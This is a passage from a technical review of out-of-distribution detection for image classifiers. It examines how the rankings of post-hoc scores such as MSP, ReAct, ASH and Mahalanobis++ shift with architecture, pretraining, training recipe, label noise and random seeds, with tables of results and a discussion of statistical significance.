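| Tissue images | 3 | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| Newsgroup posts, average of six pairs | 4 or 5 | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| Surgical images | 7 | 50.2% | 81.1% |
| News headlines | 7 | 74.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 83.3% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 76.0% | 72.1% |

Nearest neighbours also beat the MSP in the first six rows and lost to it on both ImageNet benchmarks. The number of classes may not be the cause, because the networks, images and outliers change too. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 has the fewest such differences, since both use the same architecture, training recipe and type of image. Gutbrod and colleagues also suggest that having few classes helps feature-based scores, but they did not test it. Training on the same images with 100 labels and then with 20, which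 SuperCIFAR-100 makes possible, would isolate the effect of the number of labels.

A few scores are reliably decent on natural images. The relative Mahalanobis distance was in the top four for near-OOD on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, but never first. TempScale, which divides the logits by a constant before computing the MSP, was also in the top four on all three, and it came first on ImageNet-200. Poor results carry over more reliably than good ones, although the multi-layer Mahalanobis method was last on one dataset and first on another. Gram did poorly on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, with near-OOD AUROCs between 52% and 68%, though its implementation may be partly responsible.

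Zhang and colleagues also report that methods with better far-OOD results on ImageNet-1K tend to have better near-OOD results. For the 19 post-hoc methods, the linear correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.90, but the rank correlation is only 0.42, and it falls to −0.17 without the four weakest methods. Far-OOD results on ImageNet-1K therefore help identify the methods that fail, but are almost no help in ranking the rest. On CIFAR-10, far-OOD results are a good guide to near-OOD performance, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for 17 of the methods.

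## Does a ranking hold when the architecture or the pretraining changes?

Zhang and colleagues ran several post-hoc scores on three ready-made ImageNet-1K classifiers: the ResNet-50 used for their main results and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did significantly worse on the transformers. The relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50.

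The transformers classified more accurately than the convolutional ResNet-50 (about 81% against 76%), so Zhang and colleagues had expected them to be better at OOD detection. They found no clear advantage, and suspect that most post-hoc scores are tailored to convolutional networks.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports results for 21 scores on eight networks. The table gives the FPR@95 for six of these scores on its 655 mislabelled validation images. A score that ignored the image would have an FPR@95 of 95%.

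| Network | MSP | ReAct | ASH | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 96.9% | 86.4% | 91.0% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 71.1% | 95.9% | 79.7% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 70.5% | 86.7% | 75.6% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 75.7% | 95.1% | 84.6% | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 78.5% | 95.7% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
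| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 66.7% | 87.2% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 69.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 71.1% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 74.8% | 64.4% |

The first three networks are convolutional and the rest are transformers. ASH performed about as well as the MSP on the ResNet-50 but was nearly useless on five of the others. One of those five is ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, so ASH's failures are not limited to transformers.

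ReAct's results were the opposite of what OpenOOD would suggest. It failed on the ResNet-50 by both error rate and AUROC, with an AUROC of 54.5% against 71.8% for the MSP. On the other seven networks, its advantage depended on the metric. It had a lower error rate than the MSP on six of them but a higher AUROC on only three. The disagreement with OpenOOD is most likely due to the training recipe, because the two studies used differently trained ResNet-50s from different software libraries.

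### What ReAct and ASH assume about activations

A ResNet sets negative activations to zero and then averages the activations to get its feature vector, so no entry is negative. ReAct and ASH were developed on networks like this, in which a few entries are occasionally very large. A ViT or a ConvNeXt instead applies a normalisation step that recentres the entries, so many are negative.

ReAct with a cap of 2 turns the feature vector (−6, −1, 1, 4) into (−6, −1, 1, 2). It trims the 4 but leaves the −6, which can raise a logit just as much if its weight is negative. ASH, set to remove the lower half of the values, produces (0, 0, 1, 4), deleting the entry with the largest magnitude. The ASH variant in the table then multiplies the remaining values by exp(S/S′), where S is the sum of the entries before removal and S′ the sum afterwards. In a ResNet, S is at least as large as S′, and the ratio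 reflects how widely the activation is spread. Here the ratio is −2/5, which does not reflect spread.

This explains ASH's results reasonably well, but not ReAct's. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 classifiers on NINCO, their hand-checked outlier set, and averaged FPR@95 over its 64 classes. They applied ReAct's cap to the energy score, so comparing that score with and without the cap isolates the cap's effect. The cap lowered FPR@95 on 19 of the 26 classifiers, including 11 of the 15 transformers. The two large failures were both on convolutional networks, where the cap raised FPR@95 by 19.5 points on a ResNet-50 and by 35.7 points on an EfficientNetV2-M. On the other 24 networks, it changed FPR@95 by about six points at most, perhaps because Bitterwolf and colleagues set the cap to trim only the top 1% of activations.

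The energy score itself performs poorly on many modern networks. Of the 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K alone, 11 had a higher error rate with the energy score than with the MSP. On ConvNeXt-B, the error rate was 64.7% with the MSP and 89.1% with the energy score, and the cap reduced the latter only to 85.9%. With pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K, the energy score had a lower error rate than the MSP on eight of nine classifiers, although it had a higher AUROC on only four of them.

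### Which scores did well across 26 classifiers?

The best detector in this evaluation was the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which accepted 27.5% of NINCO images. The same score accepted 85.9% on the ResNet-50 and 87.4% on an EfficientNet that had learned from JFT-300M, a large collection of web images. Counting wins over all 26 classifiers gives this picture:

| Score | Classifiers on which it beat the MSP | Classifiers on which it was best | Lowest to highest error rate |
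|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cosine | 23 | 10 | 39.1% to 84.1% |
| Cosine | 23 | 3 | 39.3% to 73.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 | 6 | 31.2% to 74.0% |
| ViM | 17 | 2 | 32.6% to 89.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 15 | 2 | 27.5% to 87.4% |
| ReAct | 14 | 2 | 37.4% to 97.4% |
| Energy score | 11 | 0 | 36.9% to 89.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10 | 0 | 45.0% to 86.9% |

The cosine score is the largest cosine similarity between an image's feature vector and the average feature vector of any class. The relative cosine score passes these similarities through a softmax first, so it also depends on how much the highest similarity exceeds the others. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the relative Mahalanobis distance is the best or nearly the best choice for most models. The two cosine scores beat the MSP slightly more often, although the relative cosine score failed badly on one ResNet.

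The choice of score can also change which network looks better. ConvNeXt-B and the ViT had almost the same accuracy (86.3% and 86.0%), and both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ConvNeXt-B had a lower error rate than the ViT with the MSP (47.2% against 51.9%) but a much higher one with the Mahalanobis distance (49.6% against 27.5%). The difference can be even larger for a single class. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 8% of photographs of the long-tailed silverfish, an insect, on the ViT and 92% on ConvNeXt-B, while the MSP accepted 59% and 35%.

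### One architecture with different pretraining

Several of the classifiers are ViTs of the same size and input resolution, so comparing them can show the effect of pretraining with the architecture fixed. All of them were last trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Earlier training | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 69.8% |
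| ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-21K, DeiT III recipe | 86.7% | 61.8% | 53.9% | 48.8% | 47.7% |
| CLIP, on captioned web images | 86.6% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.2% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 47.3% | 40.2% |

ImageNet-12K is ImageNet-21K without the classes that have few images. The last three networks are more accurate than the second, but even their best scores have much higher error rates. The ranking of the scores also changes, with the Mahalanobis distance first in the second row but behind the plain MSP in the last.

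Across all the models, the MSP's error rate tended to fall as accuracy rose. That relationship disappeared when each model used its best score instead. The 12 classifiers without extra pretraining then all had error rates between 54% and 64%, although their accuracies ranged from 78% to 85%. A pretrained ResNet had an error rate of 40.7% with an accuracy of only 82.3%.

Seven architectures appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, though the two versions can differ in other training details. Pretraining lowered the MSP's error rate on NINCO by an average of 12.9 points, and the best score's by 17.2 points. Most of the scores with the largest gains use the feature vector directly, which suggests that pretraining improves the features more than the gain in accuracy shows. On the much harder Fi-ImageNet-1k images, pretraining again helped in all seven pairs, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k*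 reports an average gain of only 4.7 points.

### Black, white and noisy images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images of one simple kind, such as plain black, plain white or noise. A covered lens or a broken camera could produce similar inputs, and any good detector should reject them. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

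Some of the scores that did best on natural photographs did worst here. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. On ConvNeXt-B without pretraining, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none. Even on the pretrained ViT, ViM accepted all the white images. The two cosine scores did much better, each failing several tests on only seven classifiers.

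A plausible reason is that a blank image activates few features, so its feature vector is short. If that vector is near the centre of the training data, a distance-based method will score the image as in-distribution. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vector's length, which would explain why the cosine scores mostly avoided the problem.

Average results on NINCO do not show these failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests beside the average. That number depends as much on the network as on the detection score. Of the ViT variants they compared using the relative Mahalanobis distance, only one with ordinary ImageNet-21K pretraining passed every test.

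### Mahalanobis++

In 2025, Müller and Hein proposed Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length one, as the nearest-neighbour score does, and then computes the usual Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose a class average is 4 units from the origin, an image's features point in the same direction but are 8 units long, and the training features have a standard deviation of 1 along that direction. The ordinary squared distance is 16, so the image looks unusual. After scaling, the image is very close to the class average.

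Mahalanobis++ had a lower error rate than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on seven of the eight networks in the table. The largest improvement was on DINOv3-7B, where the error rate fell from 93.0% to 74.8%. The scaling in Mahalanobis++ made almost no difference on the ViT, where the ordinary distance already performed very well on NINCO. The same scaling improved the relative Mahalanobis distance on six of the eight networks.

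*Fi-ImageNet-1k* extends the comparison to 30 classifiers. Of the 21 scores, the scaled relative distance had the lowest error rate on 18 classifiers, and some version of the Mahalanobis distance was best on 24. This is the most stable ranking across architectures in any of these experiments, but it comes from a single outlier set. When EVA02-L was tested on 14 older outlier sets, Mahalanobis++ was best on six, and six other scores were each best on at least one of the remaining eight.

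Scaling also helped on the small datasets in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and in 61% on fine-tuned ViTs. However, scaling rarely made the distance a leading score on these datasets.

### Can the features predict which score will work?

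The same study looks for a way to choose a score without any OOD data. It measures how close each network is to neural collapse, a state that well-trained networks approach. In this state, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages line up with the weights of the last layer. The VGG-13 networks were close to this state and the ViTs were far from it.

On the ViTs, the leading scores in every OOD group included some that measure how badly the main directions of the training features reproduce an image's feature vector, such as ViM's residual. On the VGG-13 networks, the leading scores were mostly based on logits, class averages or decision boundaries. This comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because the ViTs started from pretrained weights and the VGG-13 networks started from scratch.

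For each of 22 scores, the study then fitted a model that predicts from eight measurements of collapse whether the score will be among the leaders. It fitted these models on VGG-13 and applied them to ResNet-18, where they produced a shortlist of about eight scores per network. The study judged a shortlist by its regret:

regret = error of the best score on the shortlist − error of the best of all 22 scores

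The error here is a variant of AURC, the failure-detection metric that Jaeger and colleagues recommend.

| Outliers | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The study's main result is that the shortlist cuts regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using the same score. That comparison favors the shortlist, because only one of its eight scores has to be good, and the user still has to find it. The reduction is 36% for near and mid outliers and 65% for far ones when the comparison is with random shortlists of the same size. On fine-tuned ViTs and on 47 ImageNet classifiers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. The measurements therefore help only when the new network is closely related to those used to fit the models.

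### Has the network already seen the unknown classes?

Pretraining can also expose a network to the test's "unknown" classes, the leak that Kirchheim and colleagues warned about. A network pretrained on labelled donuts may keep features that separate donuts from bagels, even if its final classifier has no donut class. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this concern about using networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because ImageNet-21K contains many of the CIFAR-100 classes.

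Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each NINCO class for overlap with the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21K. Comparing a pretrained network's error rates on the two groups would not be enough, since one group might simply contain harder classes. Several networks without pretraining did in fact score quite differently on the two. The relevant quantity is the extra benefit of pretraining on the overlapping classes:

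extra benefit = (error without pretraining − error with it, on overlapping classes) − (the same difference, on the other classes)

For example, if pretraining lowered the error rate from 70% to 40% on overlapping classes and from 60% to 35% on the others, the extra benefit for the overlapping classes would be five percentage points. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the groups.

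The composition of NINCO supports their conclusion. More than half of its classes come from Species, a dataset of species chosen for their absence from ImageNet-21K, yet pretraining greatly improved results on NINCO. Exposure also does not guarantee detection, since the best detector accepted nearly all the Galápagos fur seals even though ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class. Still, 64 classes are too few to rule out a moderate effect of exposure, and a species missing from ImageNet-21K by name may appear in it under a broader label, such as octopus.

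A list of class names is less helpful for CLIP and DINO models, which learn from huge collections of web images without a fixed set of classes. Zhang and colleagues compared three ViTs of the same size on ImageNet-1K: an ordinary supervised classifier, CLIP used without further training, and DINOv2 with a trained last layer. Compared with the supervised classifier, CLIP was much better on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD ones, while DINOv2 was better on both. These averages do not separate classes seen in pretraining from unseen ones, so they cannot show how much of the advantage came from prior exposure.

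Indirect evidence suggests that the pretraining data of vision-language models included many of the "unknown" classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, supplying the correct names of the OOD objects lowered the average FPR@95 of the eight models tested to 13.8%, from 77.8% with the best scores that used only the ID names. A model could hardly match a photograph to the word "tayra" without having learned something about tayras. But this knowledge was of little use to the scores that used only the ID names. Similarly, on NINCO, CLIP without further training accepted at least 67% of the images as ID, more than any of the ImageNet-1K classifiers did with its best score.

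The effect of adding labelled classes is harder to interpret. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, inserting an ImageNet-12K stage between CLIP training and ImageNet-1K training lowered the error rate by 3.4 points and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. On NINCO, the best score's error rate fell by 9 points for one such network and by 14.6 for another. The extra labels could have improved the features in general or taught the network some of the test classes. Pretraining one network without the test classes and another without an equal number of unrelated classes would separate the two explanations.

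How much pretraining exposure to the test classes matters depends on where the detector will be used. A detector that will encounter common animals and foods can fairly rely on what the network learned about them in pretraining. But web images are unlikely to include a new kind of factory defect, so a benchmark of familiar objects may overstate how well a detector will find one.

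## Does a ranking hold across training recipes and repeated runs?

ReAct's conflicting results on two differently trained ResNet-50s suggest that a ranking can change even when the architecture stays the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested this directly in *One Model, Many Behaviors* by running 21 post-hoc methods on each of 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet-1K but in different ways.

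One of the 56 networks used the standard training recipe. Another 15 used adversarial training, on images altered to make the network misclassify them, and 22 used various augmentations. Seven first learned features by contrastive or self-supervised training, ten used modern recipes designed for high accuracy, and one had frozen random filters. The eight outlier sets fall into four categories. The near and far categories contain the same sets as OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark. The extreme category contains MNIST's digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, and the synthetic category contains the images from Bitterwolf and colleagues' unit tests.

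Krumpl and colleagues used validation images to retune each method's settings for these networks, so when a method fails on another training recipe, settings chosen for the standard recipe are unlikely to be the cause.

### How much of the AUROC depends on the recipe?

An analysis of variance divides the variation in a set of results among its possible causes. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on network 1 and 70% on network 2, while detector B has 80% on both. The overall average is 80%. Network 1 averages 85% and network 2 averages 75%, so the choice of network moves the result by five points in either direction. Both detectors average 80%, so the choice of detector has no effect on its own. What remains is the interaction, which for detector A on network 1 is:

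AUROC − network average − detector average + overall average = 90 − 85 − 80 + 80 = 5

The interaction is also five points, up or down, in the other three cases. When the effects are squared and summed, the network and the interaction each account for half of the variation. Each detector is better on one of the networks, and neither is better overall.

Krumpl and colleagues did the same with three causes: the network (which they call the model), the method and the outlier category.

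| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.2% |
| Network and method together (interaction) | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Method | 7.1% |
| Method and category together | 5.3% |
| Network and category together | 3.4% |
| All three together | 8.7% |
| Remainder | 10.6% |

The outlier category matters most, mainly because near-OOD images are hard for every method. Without those images, the category's share falls to about 7% and the interaction between network and method rises to about a third. This interaction was larger than the separate effects of network and method combined, whichever category was left out.

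Only the rows that involve the method affect a ranking, because the others raise or lower every method equally. Those four rows add up to 42%. The method's general advantage accounts for a sixth of that, and its interaction with the network accounts for half.

Each recipe is represented by a single trained network, so the interaction includes chance differences between training runs as well as effects of the recipe. The collection allows one rough check because it includes an "adversarially trained" network whose images were altered by zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Its average AUROC over 21 methods was 88.9%, against 89.1% for the standard network. This suggests that chance has little effect on the average, but individual methods could still vary.

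### Why ReAct works best on the standard recipe

ReAct, ASH and SCALE all achieved their best or nearly their best results on the standard network. SCALE is a successor to ASH that rescales the activations without removing any.

Krumpl and colleagues compared the standard network with three more heavily regularised ones, trained with MixUp, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with stronger augmentation, averaged weights and label smoothing, which trains the network not to give any class a probability near 100%. The table shows the FPR@95 of two methods with iNaturalist as the outlier set.

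| Recipe | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct beats the maximum logit by 14 points on the standard network but trails it by 11 on the TorchVision 2 network, which is five points more accurate. Switching to the second network for its accuracy would also reverse the ranking of the two methods.

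In the standard network, the average activation is nearly the same for every feature on ID images, but lower and more uneven on OOD images. ReAct exploits this difference by capping the peaks. The difference shrinks under MixUp and CutMix. With TorchVision 2, the feature vectors are only about a third as long as in the standard network and far more of their entries are close to zero, so ReAct has few distinctive peaks to cap.

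Krumpl and colleagues describe the features as increasingly compressed. The features did shrink in length and spread, but they effectively used about twice as many directions with TorchVision 2 as with the standard recipe. A simple loss of dimensions therefore cannot explain ReAct's failure.

Methods that rely on distances or on correlations between features were more stable. Relative to the standard network, Gram lost 1.7 AUROC points on average and fDBD lost 2.2. Krumpl and colleagues recommend such methods, including nearest neighbours, Gram and the relative Mahalanobis distance, for heavily regularised networks.

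### Which methods ranked highest on average?

Krumpl and colleagues also ranked the 21 methods on each network and averaged the ranks over all 56. A method that was no better or worse than the rest would average 11. SCALE came first with a mean rank of 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22).

The paper's text is inconsistent about second place. One passage lists NNGuide, ASH and fDBD directly after SCALE. (NNGuide adjusts the energy score by an image's similarity to its nearest training images.) A later passage puts Gram second, with a mean rank of 6.54 and an interval from 5.84 to 7.24. Both can be correct only if the first list is limited to methods that combine features with logits, which would exclude Gram but not the other four. That is plausible, but the order can't be confirmed because the text gives mean ranks only for SCALE and Gram. The intervals for SCALE and Gram overlap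 in any case.

SCALE depends on the standard recipe, and it probably came first because many of the 56 networks are close to standard. Five of the adversarially trained networks, for example, had such small alterations that their accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the standard network's. SCALE would probably have done less well on a collection with more MixUp and CutMix networks.

Gram ranked high in Krumpl and colleagues' study but did poorly in OpenOOD. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, and two of their four categories contain digits, clothing and synthetic images. Gram uses the network's early layers, which may be especially good at recognising such simple images.

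### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues reported in 2022 that classifiers with higher accuracy were also better at open-set recognition. Galil and colleagues found a similar positive correlation for the MSP across hundreds of pretrained networks, but Wang and colleagues found a negative correlation in their large-scale tests.

Krumpl and colleagues found that average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard network, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that point, AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.08). They conclude that the earlier studies each covered a different part of the same curve.

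These correlations make the pattern look weaker than it is. Krumpl and colleagues report that even an overall correlation of 0.04 is highly significant, which would take several thousand data points, so they must have pooled the results of individual methods and outlier sets. The large differences between methods and between outlier sets obscure the effect of accuracy. With one average AUROC per network, taken from their published table, the rank correlation is 0.74 for the 29 networks below the standard accuracy and −0.58 for the other 27.

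The decline does not mean that accuracy itself is harmful. Several networks had almost the same accuracy but very different average AUROCs:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| A3, a short modern recipe | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.4% | 79.0% |

Among the ten modern recipes, accuracy and AUROC were not significantly correlated. The decline more likely occurs because the heavy regularisation used to train the most accurate networks also changes their features and logits in ways that hurt many detectors.

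Comparing networks that differ in both architecture and recipe can hide such an effect. Suppose a small network has an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 80%, and a large one has 80% and 90%. A new recipe adds four points of accuracy to each but takes away five points of AUROC. The four networks then have these results:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small, old recipe | 70% | 80% |
| Small, new recipe | 74% | 75% |
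| Large, old recipe | 80% | 90% |
| Large, new recipe | 84% | 85% |

Across all four, higher accuracy tends to go with higher AUROC, but the recipe that improves accuracy makes detection worse on both architectures. Vaze et al. and Galil et al. compared many architectures, so their correlations may partly reflect the benefits of larger or better designs.

The effect of accuracy also depends on the score. In the 56-network study, the rise below standard accuracy was steep for the MSP and modest for nearest neighbours, while the decline above it was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct and negligible for Gram. The MSP benefits directly from accuracy because its average AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified ID images but only 67.7% for misclassified ones. If those two figures stayed the same, five extra points of accuracy would raise the overall AUROC by 0.05 × (90.7 − 67.7), or about 1.2 points,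 because fewer ID images would be misclassified. Gram's average AUROC was 89.7% for both groups, so it would gain nothing.

Training length can also affect detection. Tajwar and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths, from 50 to 500 epochs. Detection of SVHN seemed to get worse after 200 epochs, and higher accuracy did not always come with a higher AUROC.

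### Training on wrong labels

Benchmarks usually train their classifiers on carefully labelled data, which many real projects don't have. In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund trained 396 classifiers on clean and partly wrong labels and tested 20 post-hoc methods on each. They used three architectures, 22 sets of labels, three random seeds and two stopping points. Some of the wrong labels were human mistakes and others were artificial.

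The median AUROC fell by more than five points when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The next table gives each method's best AUROC with clean labels and with a high rate of real label errors. Clothing1M consists of pictures from shopping websites.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 94.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
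| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| ReAct | 90.9% | 84.5% | 82.6% | 73.1% |
| Energy score | 91.3% | 83.0% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| MSP | 91.3% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |

The feature-based methods at the top kept most of their performance on Clothing1M, while the other three lost around ten points. However, each figure comes from the best of 18 combinations of architecture, seed and stopping point, which favours methods whose results vary widely. Gram did well on ResNet-18 but often did worse than guessing on the other two architectures.

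Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also explain why the MSP's results follow accuracy so closely. The MSP's median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%, and using a more accurate classifier raised it only slightly. Accuracy therefore helps the MSP mainly by reducing the number of misclassified images. However, accuracy does not fully predict detection performance. Randomly changed labels hurt detection more than the same number of human labelling errors, although the resulting classifiers were about equally accurate.

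### How much can retraining change the result?

In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet-1K, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies ranged from 74.25% to 74.46%. The table shows FPR@95 averaged over their four outlier sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures).

| Run | MSP | Energy score | RankFeat |
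|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 57.6% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 65.4% | 54.2% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 55.4% | 53.4% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 56.6% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 57.4% | 43.1% |

RankFeat is the best of the three methods on runs 2, 3 and 5, but it is worse than the energy score on run 1 and the worst of the three on run 4. A paper that used only one run could report that RankFeat was 14 points better than the energy score (run 5) or 14 points worse (run 4). On iNaturalist alone, RankFeat's error rate ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%.

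The energy score beat the MSP by 9.9 to 11.6 points in every run. Contamination in Places and Textures affects the absolute error rates, but it can't explain the differences between runs, because every run used the same test images.

Results on CIFAR-10 varied even more. Fang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks. With iSUN scenes as the outlier set, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 4.5% on one network and 85.5% on another. The FPR@95 of MSP on SVHN ranged from 65.2% to 77.8%.

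Fang and colleagues propose averaging the features or logits of several networks. Averaging across four DenseNets lowered RankFeat's mean error rate on iNaturalist from 63.1% to 40.9%, and its standard deviation from 14.0 to 5.4 points. The drop in standard deviation is partly an artefact, because they drew each group of four from the same five networks. Any two groups therefore shared at least three networks and were bound to give similar results.

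### What can three runs show?

On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, OpenOOD reports these average AUROCs and standard deviations over its three training runs:

- MSP: 88.03% ± 0.25
- TempScale: 88.09% ± 0.31
- Mahalanobis distance: 84.20% ± 2.40

For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n separate runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

√[(s₁² + s₂²) / n]

The standard error of the difference between MSP and TempScale is √[(0.25² + 0.31²)/3], or 0.23 points. The gap of 0.06 points is about a quarter of that, so these results give no reason to prefer either method. If each method were tested on separate runs, detecting a true difference this small with 80% probability would take about 350 runs per method.

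The MSP leads the Mahalanobis distance by 3.83 points, with a standard error of 1.39. The lead is 2.75 times its standard error, which would be significant in a large sample. But with only three runs and such unequal deviations, the threshold in Welch's t-test, the usual test for this case, is about 4.2 times the standard error, so the lead is not significant.

The calculation is too cautious for post-hoc methods, because OpenOOD runs them all on the same three networks. A network that is good for one method may be good for another, and a paired test removes this shared variation by comparing the methods network by network. Its precision depends on the correlation r between their results:

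variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

If the results for MSP and TempScale had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of their difference would be 0.06 points, at least as large as the gap between them. A paired test requires each method's result on each network, so OpenOOD's averages and standard deviations alone are not enough.

In Fang and colleagues' table, the energy score leads the MSP by an average of 10.7 points, with a paired standard error of 0.3, so five runs are more than enough to show that it is better. RankFeat leads the energy score by 0.8 points with a standard error of 5.3, so the same five runs cannot show which of those two is better.

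Pairing helps less when comparing training methods, because each method trains its own networks. These comparisons include the full variation between runs, so they need more runs.

### One public network for ImageNet-1K

Many papers use the same public ResNet-50 as OpenOOD for their ImageNet-1K results. This makes the results easy to reproduce but doesn't show how much they vary between runs. It may also favour methods that suit this network, since researchers who develop a score on it will keep the variants that work there.

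Fang and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-1K. Across the five, the standard deviation of AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.5 points for the MSP, 0.3 for the energy score and 11.5 for RankFeat. A small gain over the energy score on one network could therefore be real if the new method varies about as little, but it is weak evidence if the method varies as much as RankFeat. Fang and colleagues released their trained networks, so anyone can test a new post-hoc score on all five without training anything.

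### Tests with many runs

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how often chance determines which method ranks first in an open-set test. They ran 1,000 trials per dataset, each time splitting the classes at random into ID and OOD, training a ResNet-18 and testing five methods. They then simulated 10,000 typical papers by drawing five results for each method and recording which method had the highest average.

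ODIN usually had the best chance of winning, but temperature scaling and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class to the classifier, also had a substantial chance. With Tiny ImageNet and one version of the AUPR, every method had more than a 15% chance, including the MSP baseline. Only six of the pairwise comparisons showed a significant difference with five or fewer runs, and several others did not show one even with 1,000 runs.

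Kirchheim and colleagues drew the five results for each method separately and used an unpaired test, so their figures overstate the problem for a paper that runs all its methods on the same splits and networks. The figures apply more directly to comparisons of averages from different papers.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments on image classification and forecasting, each run with 100 seeds. The results often did not follow a bell curve, and the usual three to ten runs did not show their full range, especially rare bad outcomes. The experiments did not cover OOD detection, but RankFeat's results suggest that an average and a standard deviation can hide similar failures there.

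### Repeated runs in recent papers

Some recent papers do report results from several seeds. *DUO* (2026) tests a detector based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Over five seeds, the detector's average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.4 points with CIFAR-10 as ID and 1.7 points with CIFAR-100. The deviation on one dataset may therefore be a poor estimate of the deviation on another.

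*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that the average AUROC of a method called GOEN ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% over five seeds. The paper calls this robust, but the 2.4-point range is larger than many claimed improvements, including the 1.63% reported for FOLD.

The measured uncertainty also depends on what the seeds change. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) introduces a detector with its own random starting values. In a CIFAR-10 test with five sets of these values on each of OpenOOD's three networks, changing the values affected the results much less than retraining the classifier did. Repeating only the detector's random steps on one saved network would therefore understate the uncertainty.

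The same problem affects OOD detection on text. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) notes that earlier comparisons mostly relied on a single model, and uses five checkpoints and three seeds instead.

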